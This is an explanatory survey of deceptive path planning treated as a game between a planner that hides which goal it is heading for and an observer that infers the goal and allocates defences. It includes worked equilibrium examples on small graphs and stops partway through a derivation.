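# Deceptive path planning as a game between a planner and an observer: equilibria, randomization and the value of hiding a goal

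## Why a deceptive route becomes a game

Deceptive path planning is the problem of travelling to a destination while hiding which destination it is from anyone watching for as long as possible. Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and control theory study it using examples such as a convoy taking a VIP to one of five possible addresses, or a cash truck crossing a city where thieves may be watching. The traveller is the planner and the watcher is the observer, though much of the literature calls them Attacker and Defender. Both know the candidate destinations, but only the planner knows which one is real.

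The simplest version uses a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by edges, each with a length. The planner starts at one node and has to reach one of two candidate goals. The observer sees every move, infers the goal from the route so far, and responds, for example by posting guards, sending a pursuer or blocking a road. Waiting for certainty delays the response, but acting early risks protecting the wrong place. The planner can gain from a misleading route only because the observer faces this tradeoff.

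### Planning against a fixed observer

In much of the earlier work, researchers fixed a rule for how the observer turns a partial route into probabilities over the possible goals, then searched for the route that did best against that rule.

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, took their rule from goal recognition, the branch of AI that infers an agent's aim from its actions. It rests on the assumption that a rational traveller takes a cheap route. At any node n, the observer computes for each candidate goal g

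cost difference = (cheapest cost from n to g) − (cheapest cost from the start to g)

and ranks the goals by the result: the lower the difference, the more probable the goal. Suppose both goals lie 10 units from the start, and the planner now stands 4 units from goal 1 and 6 from goal 2. The differences are −6 and −4, so the observer favours goal 1. Only the current position enters the calculation; how the planner got there makes no difference.

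A step is truthful if the observer then rates the real goal as strictly the most probable, and deceptive otherwise. Masters and Sardina distinguish two ways to deceive, using terms from the general theory of deception. *Showing the false* means making another goal look more probable than the real one. *Hiding the real* means keeping the real goal from standing out, for which a tie is enough. Every route ends truthfully because the observer eventually sees the planner stop, so what matters is the last deceptive point, which is the last node on the route where the real goal is not yet strictly the most probable.

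Geometry limits how late that point can come. Write a for the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, b for the cost from the start to the decoy, and c for the cost between the two goals. No deceptive node lies closer to the real goal than

β = (c + a − b) / 2.

If both goals are 10 units from the start and 6 units apart, β is 3, so the planner can make at most 7 of its 10 units of progress before this observer settles on the real goal.

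The simplest way to reach the limit is to visit the decoy first and then turn to the real goal. A shorter way is to aim for the tipping point between the goals and avoid every truthful node on the way. Masters and Sardina compared these on 50 problems built from video-game maps. The shortest routes averaged 215.9 in length, the decoy-first routes 375.2, and the routes that avoided truthful nodes 248.7. Both kinds of deceptive route stayed deceptive at every checkpoint up to the limit, so fully deceiving this observer required about 15% more distance than the shortest route.

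The decoy-first route also shows how odd this observer is. The planner walks up to goal 2 and leaves without stopping. Masters and Sardina point out that a person would rule out goal 2 at once, but the observer in the model considers only the planner's present position and keeps ranking goal 2 first until the planner passes the tipping point. They assume a naive observer who does not expect deception, and they defend the assumption for a first or only encounter.

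Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, had worked on continuous movement in much the same way, with a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Their observer also expects efficiency. The probability it gives a goal falls exponentially with the extra cost that the motion so far would imply if that goal were the real one. Three kinds of path follow from three objectives:

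- An exaggerated path maximizes the probability of the decoy, added up over the whole motion, so the arm swings towards the wrong bottle.
- An ambiguous path minimizes the gap between the two probabilities, so the arm moves up the middle and commits at the end.
- A switching path suggests one bottle for a while, then the other.

People naturally exaggerate when they try to deceive. When Dragan and colleagues asked six novices to draw deceptive motions for a simple on-screen robot, 67% of the drawings exaggerated the motion towards a decoy, and only about 5% were ambiguous.

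All of these paths depend, sometimes drastically, on what the planner assumes about the observer. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) extended exaggeration and ambiguity to settings where moves have random outcomes. Their model has a parameter for how efficient the observer expects the planner to be. If the observer expects almost no efficiency, it finds all the goals equally likely (given equal priors) whatever the planner does, and the best "deceptive" route is the shortest one. The planner therefore needs to know this parameter to choose the best route, and Savas and colleagues assume that it does.

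### When the observer catches on

An observer who has been deceived once has reason to interpret the same motion differently the next time. Dragan and colleagues tested this with 51 people who watched six motions each, guessed the goal halfway through, and then saw where the robot went. In the first round, the exaggerated motion fooled everyone who saw it, and the ambiguous one fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous motion was significantly more deceptive, because when there are only two goals, an observer who learns that the robot always heads for the wrong one first can infer the right one. The sample was small, and the two kinds of motion did not differ significantly over all six rounds together, so the experiment is better evidence that exaggeration becomes less deceptive with repetition than of how quickly this happens.

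Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated a much longer contest. Over 400 episodes, a neural network observer predicted the goal from roughly the first half of a route, then retrained on the full route and the true goal. An existing ambiguity planner did well at first because the network had trained only on honest routes, but it became steadily less effective because its routes barely changed. A planner that adjusted after every episode also became less effective, since it was always adapting to the previous version of the observer. Cao and colleagues' own planner, which anticipates how the observer will update, remained far more effective. But when they added a pursuer that chased towards the predicted goal, the capture rate rose with experience for every method, including theirs.

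Besides trying to stay ahead of an observer that learns, the planner can use game theory to look for a way of moving that still works when the observer knows all about it. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) sets out two questions that one-sided optimization leaves open: how the planner should move without knowing how the observer draws inferences, and how the observer should interpret a route that the planner may have chosen to mislead it. These questions have to be answered together, because the observer's interpretation of a route depends on which planners would take it, and the planner's choice of route depends on how the observer will interpret it.

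Rostobaya and colleagues also object that the earlier methods judge an exaggerated or ambiguous path by the observer's beliefs, without accounting for what the observer then does. A planner gains nothing from shifting a belief if the guards end up in the same place anyway. A model that omits the observer's actions therefore cannot be used to determine how much deception is worthwhile.

### A guarding game without movement

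A mathematical game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each for every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so a single number describes each outcome.

It helps to take movement out entirely for a moment. The planner attacks goal 1, which is worth 1, or goal 2, which is worth 2. The observer can guard only one of them, and the two choose at the same time. An attack on an unguarded goal wins what the goal is worth, and an attack on a guarded one wins nothing. The planner's winnings are:

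| | Observer guards goal 1 | Observer guards goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner attacks goal 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Planner attacks goal 2** | 2 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a plan that involves no chance, such as "attack goal 2". A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. The observer's best response to "attack goal 2" is to guard goal 2, and its best response to "attack goal 1" is to guard goal 1. The planner gets 0 in both cases, so any pure strategy is worth 0 to the planner if the observer knows it. The planner can likewise exploit an observer that always guards the same goal. It wins 1 by attacking goal 1 if the observer always guards goal 2, and 2 by attacking goal 2 if the observer always guards goal 1.

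A mixed strategy draws among several plans with stated probabilities. Let the planner attack goal 1 with probability p. If the observer guards goal 2, the planner wins p on average. If the observer guards goal 1, the planner wins 2(1 − p). An observer who knows p will choose whichever is smaller, so the planner should make the smaller one as large as possible, which happens where the two are equal:

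p = 2(1 − p), so p = 2/3.

The planner now wins 2/3 on average whatever the observer does. If the observer guards goal 2 with probability q, the planner wins an average of q by attacking goal 1 and 2(1 − q) by attacking goal 2. The planner would pick the larger, so the observer sets q = 2/3, which makes the two equal and limits the planner to 2/3.

The planner can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 2/3, and the observer can prevent it from getting more. The value of the game, which is the expected payoff when both sides play optimally, is therefore 2/3. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a value if the players can randomize among them.

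At this solution each side is indifferent between its two options. The planner wins an average of 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 by attacking goal 1 and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 by attacking goal 2. The observer loses an average of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 by guarding goal 1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 by guarding goal 2. The planner's probabilities still matter, because they keep the observer indifferent. If the planner tosses a fair coin instead, the observer guards goal 2 every time and the planner's average drops to 1/2. This loss of 1/6 is the coin toss's exploitability, the amount an opponent who knows a strategy can gain by playing a best response to it.

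The planner attacks the less valuable goal twice as often as the other, because the observer spends most of its time guarding the more valuable one.

Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949) studied an early game of this sort at the RAND Corporation. In *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, they looked for optimal attack and defence when each side knows the other's capacities but not its choice of strategy. Dragan and colleagues used a similar two-by-two game for their repeated experiment. The robot either lies about its goal or moves truthfully, and the person either trusts the motion or distrusts it. A correct guess is worth 1 to the person and −1 to the robot. The robot's optimal strategy is to lie half the time.

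In the experiment, the robot exaggerated in the first round and mixed exaggeration with ambiguity afterwards. This fooled people more often overall than constant exaggeration or constant ambiguity. Part of the advantage came from people who kept trusting the robot more than they would in the game's solution. An optimal mixed strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, but it isn't designed to exploit a weak one.

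### Private goals and beliefs

In the guarding game the planner chooses what to attack, but in deceptive path planning the goal is usually fixed before the planner sets off, and only the planner knows it. Game theorists call this private information the player's type. With two candidate goals there are two types of planner, one bound for goal 1 and one bound for goal 2. The prior is the probability of each type before any movement, and both sides know it. The planner's strategy has to specify what each type would do, including the type the planner is not, because the observer reasons about both.

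After each move the observer revises its belief, the probability it gives to each goal. If b(1) and b(2) are the beliefs before a move e, and P(e | i) is the probability that a planner bound for goal i makes that move, then Bayes' rule gives the new belief in goal 1:

new b(1) = b(1) P(e | 1) / ( b(1) P(e | 1) + b(2) P(e | 2) ).

Savas and colleagues use the same rule in their one-sided method, but they base P(e | i) on a fixed assumption about how an efficient traveller behaves. In the game, P(e | i) comes from the planner's actual strategy, including any deception.

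For example, a planner might behave in three ways at a fork in the road, where the prior probability is 3/4 for goal 1 and 1/4 for goal 2.

If both types turn left, they are pooling: the move carries no information and the belief in goal 1 stays at 3/4. If the goal-1 type always turns right and the goal-2 type always turns left, they are separating, and one move reveals everything. In between, suppose the goal-2 type always turns left and the goal-1 type turns left with probability only 1/3. A right turn then proves that the goal is goal 1. After a left turn the belief in goal 1 is

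(3/4 × 1/3) / (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1) = 1/2,

and the observer has no idea which goal to protect.

In this last case the planner turns left half the time overall, so the belief is equally likely to end at 1/2 or at 1. Its average is 3/4, where it began. The average belief stays the same under any strategy if the observer knows how each type behaves and applies Bayes' rule, so the planner cannot make such an observer wrong on average.

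Deception is still possible between rational players. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, showed that a rational player who can manipulate the information its rational opponent receives can use deception to raise its own payoff. At the fork, the planner cannot change the observer's average belief, but it can keep the observer undecided at a moment when indecision hurts the observer.

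The solution concept for games of this kind is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for each side together with beliefs for the observer, and it has two requirements:

- At every point, each side acts optimally given what it believes and given the other side's strategy.
- The beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

The qualification in the second requirement covers moves that neither type would make. For these moves, both probabilities in the formula are zero, so the rule gives 0/0, which is undefined. Rostobaya and colleagues use the weak form of the concept, which leaves the observer's belief after such a move unspecified, but their observer still has a definite response to every possible move.

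In equilibrium, the observer draws the correct inference from a route given the planner's strategy, and that strategy is optimal given how the observer acts on the inference. This resolves the circularity in the two open questions, so the planner no longer needs a model of the observer from outside the game.

### What movement adds

Much of the game theory of deception concerns computer security, where sending a false signal takes little effort. Rostobaya and colleagues stress that deception is different for a moving agent, because it can mislead only through where it goes and must still reach its goal.

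In this game the observer places one unit of defence per unit of travel, at either the real goal or the decoy, and the planner wants as few units as possible at the real goal. Suppose the direct route is 10 units long. If the observer knows the goal, it puts all 10 units there. A detour that lengthens the route to 13 units gives the observer 13 units to place, so the planner does better than that only if more than 3 of them go to the decoy. An exaggerated route can easily fail this test even if it looks very deceptive on a graph of the observer's beliefs.

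Where the shortest routes to both goals share their first stretch, the planner can follow it without revealing which goal is real or travelling any farther. If the routes split at the first step, any concealment adds distance, and from some starting points the best plan is to go straight to the goal.

Movement also gives the observer evidence. In the guarding game, the observer chooses without seeing what the planner does, but on a graph it sees each edge as the planner takes it, while there is still time to respond. The planner therefore needs to do more than pick at random, at the start, which goal to feint at. The observer's belief matters after every stretch of the route, so each stretch has to leave the observer unsure for as long as uncertainty helps the planner.

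How much a move reveals also depends on how much it lengthens each type's route. An edge on the shortest path to goal 1 adds nothing to the route of a planner bound for goal 1, but it may be a detour for one bound for goal 2. If the detour is short, the goal-2 type may find it worth taking to imitate the other type, and the observer learns little from seeing the move. If the detour is long enough, no planner bound for goal 2 would take it, and the observer can safely infer that the planner is heading for goal 1.

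## Specifying the game: moves, timing and payoffs

Whether a detour is worth taking depends on what the observer can do, when it can act, and how each side's payoff is defined, none of which the guarding game specified. Researchers have made different choices about these rules, and those choices can determine whether a planner has good reason to hide its goal on a given graph.

### What the observer can do

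In the game of Rostobaya and colleagues, the observer places one unit of defence at one of the two goals for each unit of distance the planner travels, and cannot move it later. A wrong guess wastes the units placed while the planner crosses an edge, but the observer can choose again for the next edge. The observer's choices do not lengthen any route.

The observer's decision matters more when it can commit only once. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) studies a defender with limited resources who can act early on little evidence, or wait and risk having too little time left to defend. In this setting, an ambiguous route can help the planner by delaying the defender's response as well as by misdirecting it.

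An observer that chases the planner loses position when it guesses wrong. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) places a turret at the centre of a circle that two attackers are trying to reach. The turret has to turn to face each attacker before that attacker reaches the circle. Both attackers have the same top speed, either slow or fast, and the turret doesn't know which. From one starting arrangement, turning clockwise first catches both attackers if they are slow and neither if they are fast. Turning counterclockwise first catches exactly one in both cases. Fast attackers can therefore sometimes gain by moving slowly at first, even though this delays them.

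The observer can also obstruct the planner directly. In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026), the observer switches the map from one version to another, for example by raising a road's edge weight from 1 to 10. Only some versions are reachable from the current one, so a blockage may take several steps to set up or may be permanent. The planner's best route can change during the journey, and a blockage shows the planner what the observer can do.

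### Who moves first, and who sees what

In the guarding game, the two sides chose at the same time, and the planner won 2/3 on average. The planner would win 0 if the observer could see its choice before guarding, and 1 if it could see the observer's choice before attacking. Randomizing is useful only when the choices are simultaneous, because otherwise the second mover sees what the first mover chose, even if the choice was random.

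In network interdiction research, the obstructing side usually moves first. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026), an interdictor adds delays to a limited number of edges, and an evader sees them and then takes what it believes is the shortest path to a known destination. The interdictor never has to interpret a route, so the evader has nothing to gain from a misleading one.

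In deceptive path planning, the order of moves matters at every edge. Suppose the observer considers two goals equally likely until the planner turns onto its last edge, which is 4 units long and leads only to the real goal. Rostobaya and colleagues let the observer see each edge before it allocates resources for that edge, so all 4 units go to the real goal. If both sides moved at the same time, the observer would respond one edge late. It would have to allocate those 4 units using its old belief, and on average only 2 would go to the real goal.

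*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous moves but reverses who holds the secret. A defender knows which of several assets is real and places resources among them. The other player travels across the graph and tries to infer the real asset from those placements, seeing each one only after choosing its own move for that step. In the game with changing road costs, the two sides take turns, so the planner always knows the current cost of the road it is about to take.

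### Scoring beliefs or scoring outcomes

Planners that produce exaggerated or ambiguous routes score each route by its effect on the observer's beliefs and ignore what the observer then does. Shishika and colleagues argue that this makes deception the goal, when it should be a way to improve the outcome.

The two scores can rank the same routes in opposite orders. Suppose the observer always places its resources at the goal it considers more likely, and the planner can choose between these routes:

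| | Before the goal is clear | After the goal is clear | Total belief in the real goal | Units at the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short route** | 6 units of travel, belief 0.45 | 4 units, belief 1 | 6 × 0.45 + 4 = 6.7 | 4 |
| **Long route** | 8 units of travel, belief 0.1 | 5 units, belief 1 | 8 × 0.1 + 5 = 5.8 | 5 |

A planner that minimizes the total belief takes the long route and faces more resources. Lowering the belief from 0.45 to 0.1 improves its score, but the observer was already placing all its resources at the decoy at 0.45. Pan and colleagues call this "deception for the sake of deception", as opposed to purposeful deception, which a player uses only when it improves the result.

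When the payoff is the outcome, the belief worth creating is often the one at which the other side's decision changes. Pan and colleagues give an example on a four-by-four grid with two assets. The prior is 0.2 for asset 0 and 0.8 for asset 1. The defender randomizes its first placement in such a way that, if the resources go to asset 0, the traveller's belief in asset 0 rises to 0.53. In the case they follow, the defender then keeps placing resources at asset 0 whichever asset is real, so the belief stays put until the traveller reaches a junction. The defender's payoffs from there are:

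| | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller goes to asset 0** | −19 | 1 |
| **Traveller goes to asset 1** | 4 | −25 |

If b is the belief in asset 0, the traveller is indifferent when

−19b + (1 − b) = 4b − 25(1 − b), so b = 26/49 ≈ 0.53.

These payoffs include a penalty of 25 for the defender if the traveller reaches the real asset. If the penalty were 10 and nothing else changed, the indifference point would move to 11/19, or about 0.58. A planning method that maximised uncertainty would give 0.5 in both cases.

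A player with a secret sometimes does best by leaving the opponent's belief unchanged. In one version of the road-cost game, only the obstructing player has a secret, which is its type. It is type 1 with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.2, and the types can block different roads. In equilibrium both types make the same first change to the map, so the traveller's belief in type 1 stays at 0.8. Type 2 would choose a more damaging change if the traveller already knew its type. The traveller then takes a route that costs 14 against type 1 and 29 against type 2, an average of 17. The alternative costs 53 against type 1 and 17 against type 2, an average of 45.8. The traveller would choose the same route at any belief in type 1 above about 0.24, so moving the belief to an even split would gain the obstructing player nothing. Rostobaya and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium belief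 need not be the most uncertain one when the payoff is the mission's outcome.

Belief-based payoffs still make sense if secrecy is the mission itself. They also make sense if nobody knows how the observer would use what it learns, because an outcome-based payoff is reliable only if it correctly describes the observer's options.

### An observer that intervenes by a fixed rule

An observer that can block roads may still infer the planner's goal by a fixed formula of the kind Masters and Sardina used, so giving the observer actions does not by itself turn the problem into a game.

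Suppose the observer can block the road to one of two equally likely goals. Without watching the planner, it picks the right road half the time. If its formula gives one goal a probability of 0.8 when the planner is at some junction, it expects to be right 80% of the time, so seeing the planner there is worth 0.3 to it. At a junction where the formula gives 0.5, seeing the planner is worth nothing. The planner can trade this quantity off against distance by minimizing

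(length of the route) + λ × (total worth to the observer of the junctions on it),

where λ sets how much the planner cares about concealment.

Linear programming, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, solves this efficiently. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the planner takes move a from junction s, let c(s, a) be the length of that move, and let v(s) be the value to the observer of seeing the planner at s. The program minimizes the sum of x(s, a) × (c(s, a) + λv(s)) over all junctions and moves. For every junction except the goal, the constraints require expected departures to equal expected arrivals, plus one at the start. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for all moves from s gives the probability of taking move a there. The method can also handle blockages that occur with known probabilities, because blockages that follow a fixed rule are part of the environment.

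The objective is linear only because the formula determines every v(s) before the planner chooses a strategy. This is also why the result is not an equilibrium. Say both goals are 10 units away by direct roads and 12 units away by a middle road, where the formula always gives 0.5. The direct road to goal 1 passes six junctions worth 0.3 each, and the direct road to goal 2 passes two. With λ = 2, the scores are:

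| | Direct road | Middle road |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner bound for goal 1** | 10 + 2 × 1.8 = 13.6 | 12 |
| **Planner bound for goal 2** | 10 + 2 × 0.6 = 11.2 | 12 |

The goal-1 planner takes the middle road and the goal-2 planner goes direct. An observer who knows this strategy can infer goal 1 from seeing the planner on the middle road and block it every time, while an observer using the formula learns nothing from seeing the planner there. To find an equilibrium, one would have to compute v(s) by applying Bayes' rule to the planner's strategy, so v(s) would change whenever that strategy changed.

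The fixed-rule plan can still be good if the observer does use the formula. However, "value of information" has two meanings in this literature. Some planning methods use it for an objective like this one, meaning what an observation is worth to an observer with a given inference rule. In the game-theoretic work, it means the gap between the full-information value and the value of the game, usually as a share of the full-information value. On the middle road, the planning objective gives the observation zero value, even though an observer who knows the strategy would learn everything.

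### Whether interests are strictly opposed

The guarantee that an optimal strategy provides in a zero-sum game can fail when one side cares about something the other doesn't. If the planner pays for fuel and the observer gains nothing from that expense, the payoffs no longer sum to zero. The game may then have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a player who follows one has no guarantee if the other player follows a different one.

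Rostobaya and colleagues penalize distance without this complication, because each extra unit of travel gives the observer another unit to place. They contrast their game with the earlier Eater and Mover game, which is not zero-sum. The observing player in Eater and Mover optimizes its worst-case payoff, whereas the observer in their game maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs.

Interests can also diverge because one side is mistaken. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, the evader minimizes a learned estimate of the travel cost. The interdictor knows the estimate and the true costs, and maximizes the true cost of the route the evader picks. It can therefore exploit the evader's errors as well as lengthen the roads.

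### Deadlines and wrong goals

A deadline can reveal a planner's goal even if the planner has been careful to hide it. Suppose both goals are 10 units from the start and the planner has to reach its goal within 12 units of travel. After 8 units, it is 4 units from goal 1 and 6 from goal 2. It can only reach goal 1 in time, so the observer can be sure of the goal whatever strategy the planner uses.

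Without a deadline, the planner could wander indefinitely. Rostobaya and colleagues rule this out by allowing only strategies that finish in finite time with probability 1. A deadline makes the set of possible histories finite, so the game is easier to write down, but Pan and colleagues note that their linear program grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case.

The rules must also specify what happens when the planner reaches the decoy. In the allocation game, a planner that visits the decoy and leaves has revealed its real goal, so the observer places everything there from then on. If the goals are each 10 units from the start and 6 apart, the observer places all of the last 6 units at the real goal. Visiting the decoy therefore beats going straight to the real goal only if the observer places fewer than 4 of the first 10 units there. Rostobaya and colleagues end the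 game at the decoy and add the remaining distance as a terminal cost, which has the same effect as playing on.

Pan and colleagues' game ends when the traveller reaches any asset. The traveller can't try another after reaching the wrong one, which makes misdirection much more valuable to the defender. In the road-cost game, play continues until the planner reaches its own goal.

### The main models compared

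| Model | Observer's action | Order of moves | Payoff | Interests | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and colleagues | None | Observer watches | Observer's belief | No second player | Real goal |
| Rostobaya and colleagues, allocation | Places resources irreversibly | Planner, then observer, on each edge | Resources at real goal | Zero-sum | No deadline; cost for visiting decoy |
| Bernardini and colleagues | Commits limited resources | Observer chooses when to act | Harm to the target | Attack against defence | Late action may fail |
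| Shishika and colleagues | Turns to intercept | Both move continuously | Attackers that get through | Zero-sum | All attackers caught or through; no decoy |
| Rostobaya and colleagues, road costs | Raises road costs | Alternating | Planner's travel cost | Zero-sum | No deadline; only the real goal ends play |
| Pan and colleagues | Uninformed player travels; informed player places resources | Simultaneous | Resources at real asset, minus penalty if reached | Zero-sum | Deadline; any asset ends play |
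| *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* | Adds delays | Observer first | True travel cost | Evader relies on estimates | One known destination |

### A checklist for a complete specification

A game is ready to solve when its description answers all of these questions:

- What are the nodes, edges and lengths, where does the planner start, and can it reach every candidate goal?
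- Who holds a secret, what are the possible types, and what prior do both sides know?
- What can the observer do at each point, with what budget, and can it undo it?
- Who acts first at each step, and what has each side seen by then? This includes whether the planner sees the observer's actions.
- If moves or blockages have random results, what are the probabilities?
- What does each side receive at the end of every possible course of play, for every type?
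- Does either side see its score during play? Pan and colleagues hide the running reward, because the uninformed player could otherwise use it to work out which asset is real.
- When does play end, and what happens if the planner reaches a decoy, runs out of time or never arrives?

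## Solving a two-goal game by hand

The allocation game of Rostobaya and colleagues can be solved by hand on a small graph. For each edge, the observer places units of defence equal to the edge's length at one goal, and the planner's loss is the total defence at its real goal.

The graphs below are invented, with lengths chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The prior is 0.6 for goal 1 and 0.4 for goal 2 throughout, and the planner can travel every edge in both directions.

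### How the observer responds to a known plan

To evaluate a plan, we need the observer's best response to it. Suppose the observer knows how each type behaves, and the planner doesn't react to where the units go. Then a placement doesn't affect the route, the number of units available on the next edge, or the observer's later beliefs, which depend only on the edges the planner takes. The observer can therefore treat each edge separately and put the units at whichever goal it considers more likely. If its belief is exactly 1/2, both goals are equally good choices.

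On an edge of length w, with belief b in goal 1, the real goal receives on average

w × (the larger of b and 1 − b).

The cost of an edge of length w is w if the observer is certain and w/2 if it is completely undecided, so no plan can reduce the cost below half the edge's length. The observer's decision changes at the most uncertain belief, because a unit of defence is worth the same at either goal. In the grid example of Pan and colleagues, where the payoffs were lopsided, the decision changed at 0.53 rather than 0.5.

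### A shared first stretch

In the first graph, a road of length 3 leads from the start to a fork, and a branch of length 4 leads from the fork to each goal. Both goals are 7 units away, so the planner's loss is 7 if the observer knows its goal.

Both types have to take the road to the fork. The observer learns nothing from this, keeps its belief of 0.6 in goal 1 and puts the first 3 units there. The turn at the fork reveals the goal, and the last 4 units all go to the right place. A planner bound for goal 1 pays 3 + 4 = 7, and a planner bound for goal 2 pays only 4. The average cost is

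0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8.

Neither player has to randomize to get this result. The planner can't do better by visiting the decoy first, because it would still have to travel 8 units to the real goal, and the observer would guess correctly for all 8. The observer can't do better either, since guessing goal 2 for the first 3 units would lower its average to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2.

The planner saves 1.2 compared with full information because the first 3 units go to the wrong goal 40% of the time. The planner doesn't travel any farther to get this saving, and only the goal-2 type receives it.

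### A graph where every pure plan falls short

The second graph has a direct road to each goal and a junction, A, from which the planner can reach either one.

| Edge | Length |
|---|---|
| Start to A | 2 |
| Start to goal 1 | 5 |
| Start to goal 2 | 5.5 |
| A to goal 1 | 4 |
| A to goal 2 | 4 |

The direct roads are the shortest routes, so the full-information value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 5.2. Going via A takes 6 units to either goal, a detour of 1 for the goal-1 type and 0.5 for the goal-2 type.

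If each type follows a fixed route and the observer knows both routes, the costs are:

| Plan | Goal-1 type pays | Goal-2 type pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go direct** | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| **Both go via A** | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| **Only the goal-2 type goes via A** | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| **Only the goal-1 type goes via A** | 6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

In three of the four plans, the two types take different first edges, so the observer places every unit correctly and any detour is wasted. In the fourth, both types go via A, and the observer puts the first 2 units at goal 1. The goal-2 type then saves 1.5 over its direct road, but the goal-1 type loses 1, and since the goal-1 type is more common, the average doesn't improve. Plans that backtrack or visit the decoy all cost more than 5.2. So with a pure plan, the planner can do no better than if it announced its goal.

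These plans are also unstable. Suppose only a planner bound for goal 2 goes via A, so the observer puts the first 2 units at goal 2 whenever it sees that move. A planner bound for goal 1 could then go via A and lose only 4. But if it always did so, the observer would switch those units to goal 1, the planner's loss would rise to 6, and the direct road would again be better.

Even the plan in which both go direct is unstable, although it hides nothing. The observer still needs some response in case the planner does go to A. Say it puts the 2 units at goal 1 with probability q. The goal-1 type will stay on its direct road only if

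2q + 4 ≥ 5, so q ≥ 1/2,

and the goal-2 type will stay on its own only if

2(1 − q) + 4 ≥ 5.5, so q ≤ 1/4.

No value of q satisfies both conditions, so at least one type always gains by going via A.

### Mixing the two routes

Now let the goal-2 type always go via A, and let the goal-1 type go via A with probability 2/3 and direct with probability 1/3. When the observer sees the planner go to A, its belief in goal 1 becomes

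(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/2.

The planner goes via A on 80% of trips. On those trips, the real goal receives an average of 1 unit from the first edge and 4 from the second, for a total loss of 5. On the other 20%, the goal-1 type takes its direct road and also has a loss of 5. The average loss is therefore 5.0, lower than with any pure plan.

We can check that 2/3 is the right probability by letting the goal-1 type go via A with probability p. The average cost is the sum of four parts:

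- 0.6(1 − p) × 5 for the goal-1 type's direct trips
- 0.6p × 4 for its last edge when it goes via A
- 0.4 × 4 for the goal-2 type's last edge
- 2 × (the larger of 0.6p and 0.4) for the edge from the start to A.

This comes to 5.4 − 0.6p when p is at most 2/3, and 4.6 + 0.6p when p is larger.

| Probability that the goal-1 type goes via A | Observer's belief in goal 1 at A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
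| 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.2 |

Below 2/3, the observer puts the first 2 units at goal 2, so each extra goal-1 planner that goes via A avoids them. Above 2/3, the observer switches to goal 1, so each extra goal-1 planner that goes via A takes a longer route without any benefit.

The observer has to randomize as well. If it always puts the first 2 units at goal 1 when the planner heads for A, the goal-1 type goes direct and loses 5, the goal-2 type goes via A and loses 4, and the average loss is 4.6. If it always puts them at goal 2, the goal-1 type goes via A and loses 4, the goal-2 type goes direct and loses 5.5, and the average is still 4.6. If it chooses each goal with probability 1/2, the goal-1 type loses 5 on either route, and the goal-2 type loses 5 via A or 5.5 direct. This guarantees the observer an average of at least 5.0. The planner can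 hold the average to 5.0, so that is the value of the game.

Only the goal-1 type randomizes, although it gains nothing by doing so. Its cost is 5 on either route and would also be 5 if it announced its goal. The randomizing benefits the goal-2 type, whose cost falls from 5.5 to 5. A planner who chooses a strategy before learning its goal therefore has a reason to choose these probabilities, because they lower its average cost. Once it learns that its goal is goal 1, it is indifferent between the routes and has no reason either to keep to these probabilities or to abandon them.

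Randomizing helps on the edge to A because that edge is a detour for the goal-1 type. It would make no difference on a stretch that lies on both types' shortest routes. If both types travel such a stretch together, the real goal receives 0.6 units per unit of travel. Suppose a third of the goal-1 planners took a separate road of the same length. They are 20% of all planners, and their goal would receive 1 unit per unit of travel. The other 80% would leave the observer undecided, so their real goal would receive 0.5. The average would still be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

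The goal-1 planners who go direct also avoid the 1 unit of extra travel that going via A adds. They are 20% of all planners, so average travel falls by 0.2 compared with the plan in which both types go via A.

### A rule based on progress towards the likelier goal

On the second graph, the observer's probability of 1/2 came from an indifference condition. Rostobaya and colleagues give a rule that produces a suitable probability on every edge of any graph, without solving equations.

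Call the likelier goal goal 1, and let c be the shortest distance from goal 1 that the planner has reached so far. At the start, c is the distance from the start to goal 1. Suppose the planner now crosses an edge of length w, and c falls to c′. The observer puts the w units at goal 1 with probability

(c − c′) / w

and at goal 2 otherwise. The probability never exceeds 1, because crossing an edge of length w can't bring the planner more than w closer.

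On the second graph, the start is 5 units from goal 1 and A is 4 units from it. The edge to A is 2 units long and brings the planner 1 unit closer, so the probability is 1/2, as before. The probability is 5/5 = 1 on the direct road to goal 1 and 0 on either edge into goal 2.

The rule fixes what the goal-1 type pays. On any edge, the expected number of units at goal 1 is

w × (c − c′)/w = c − c′,

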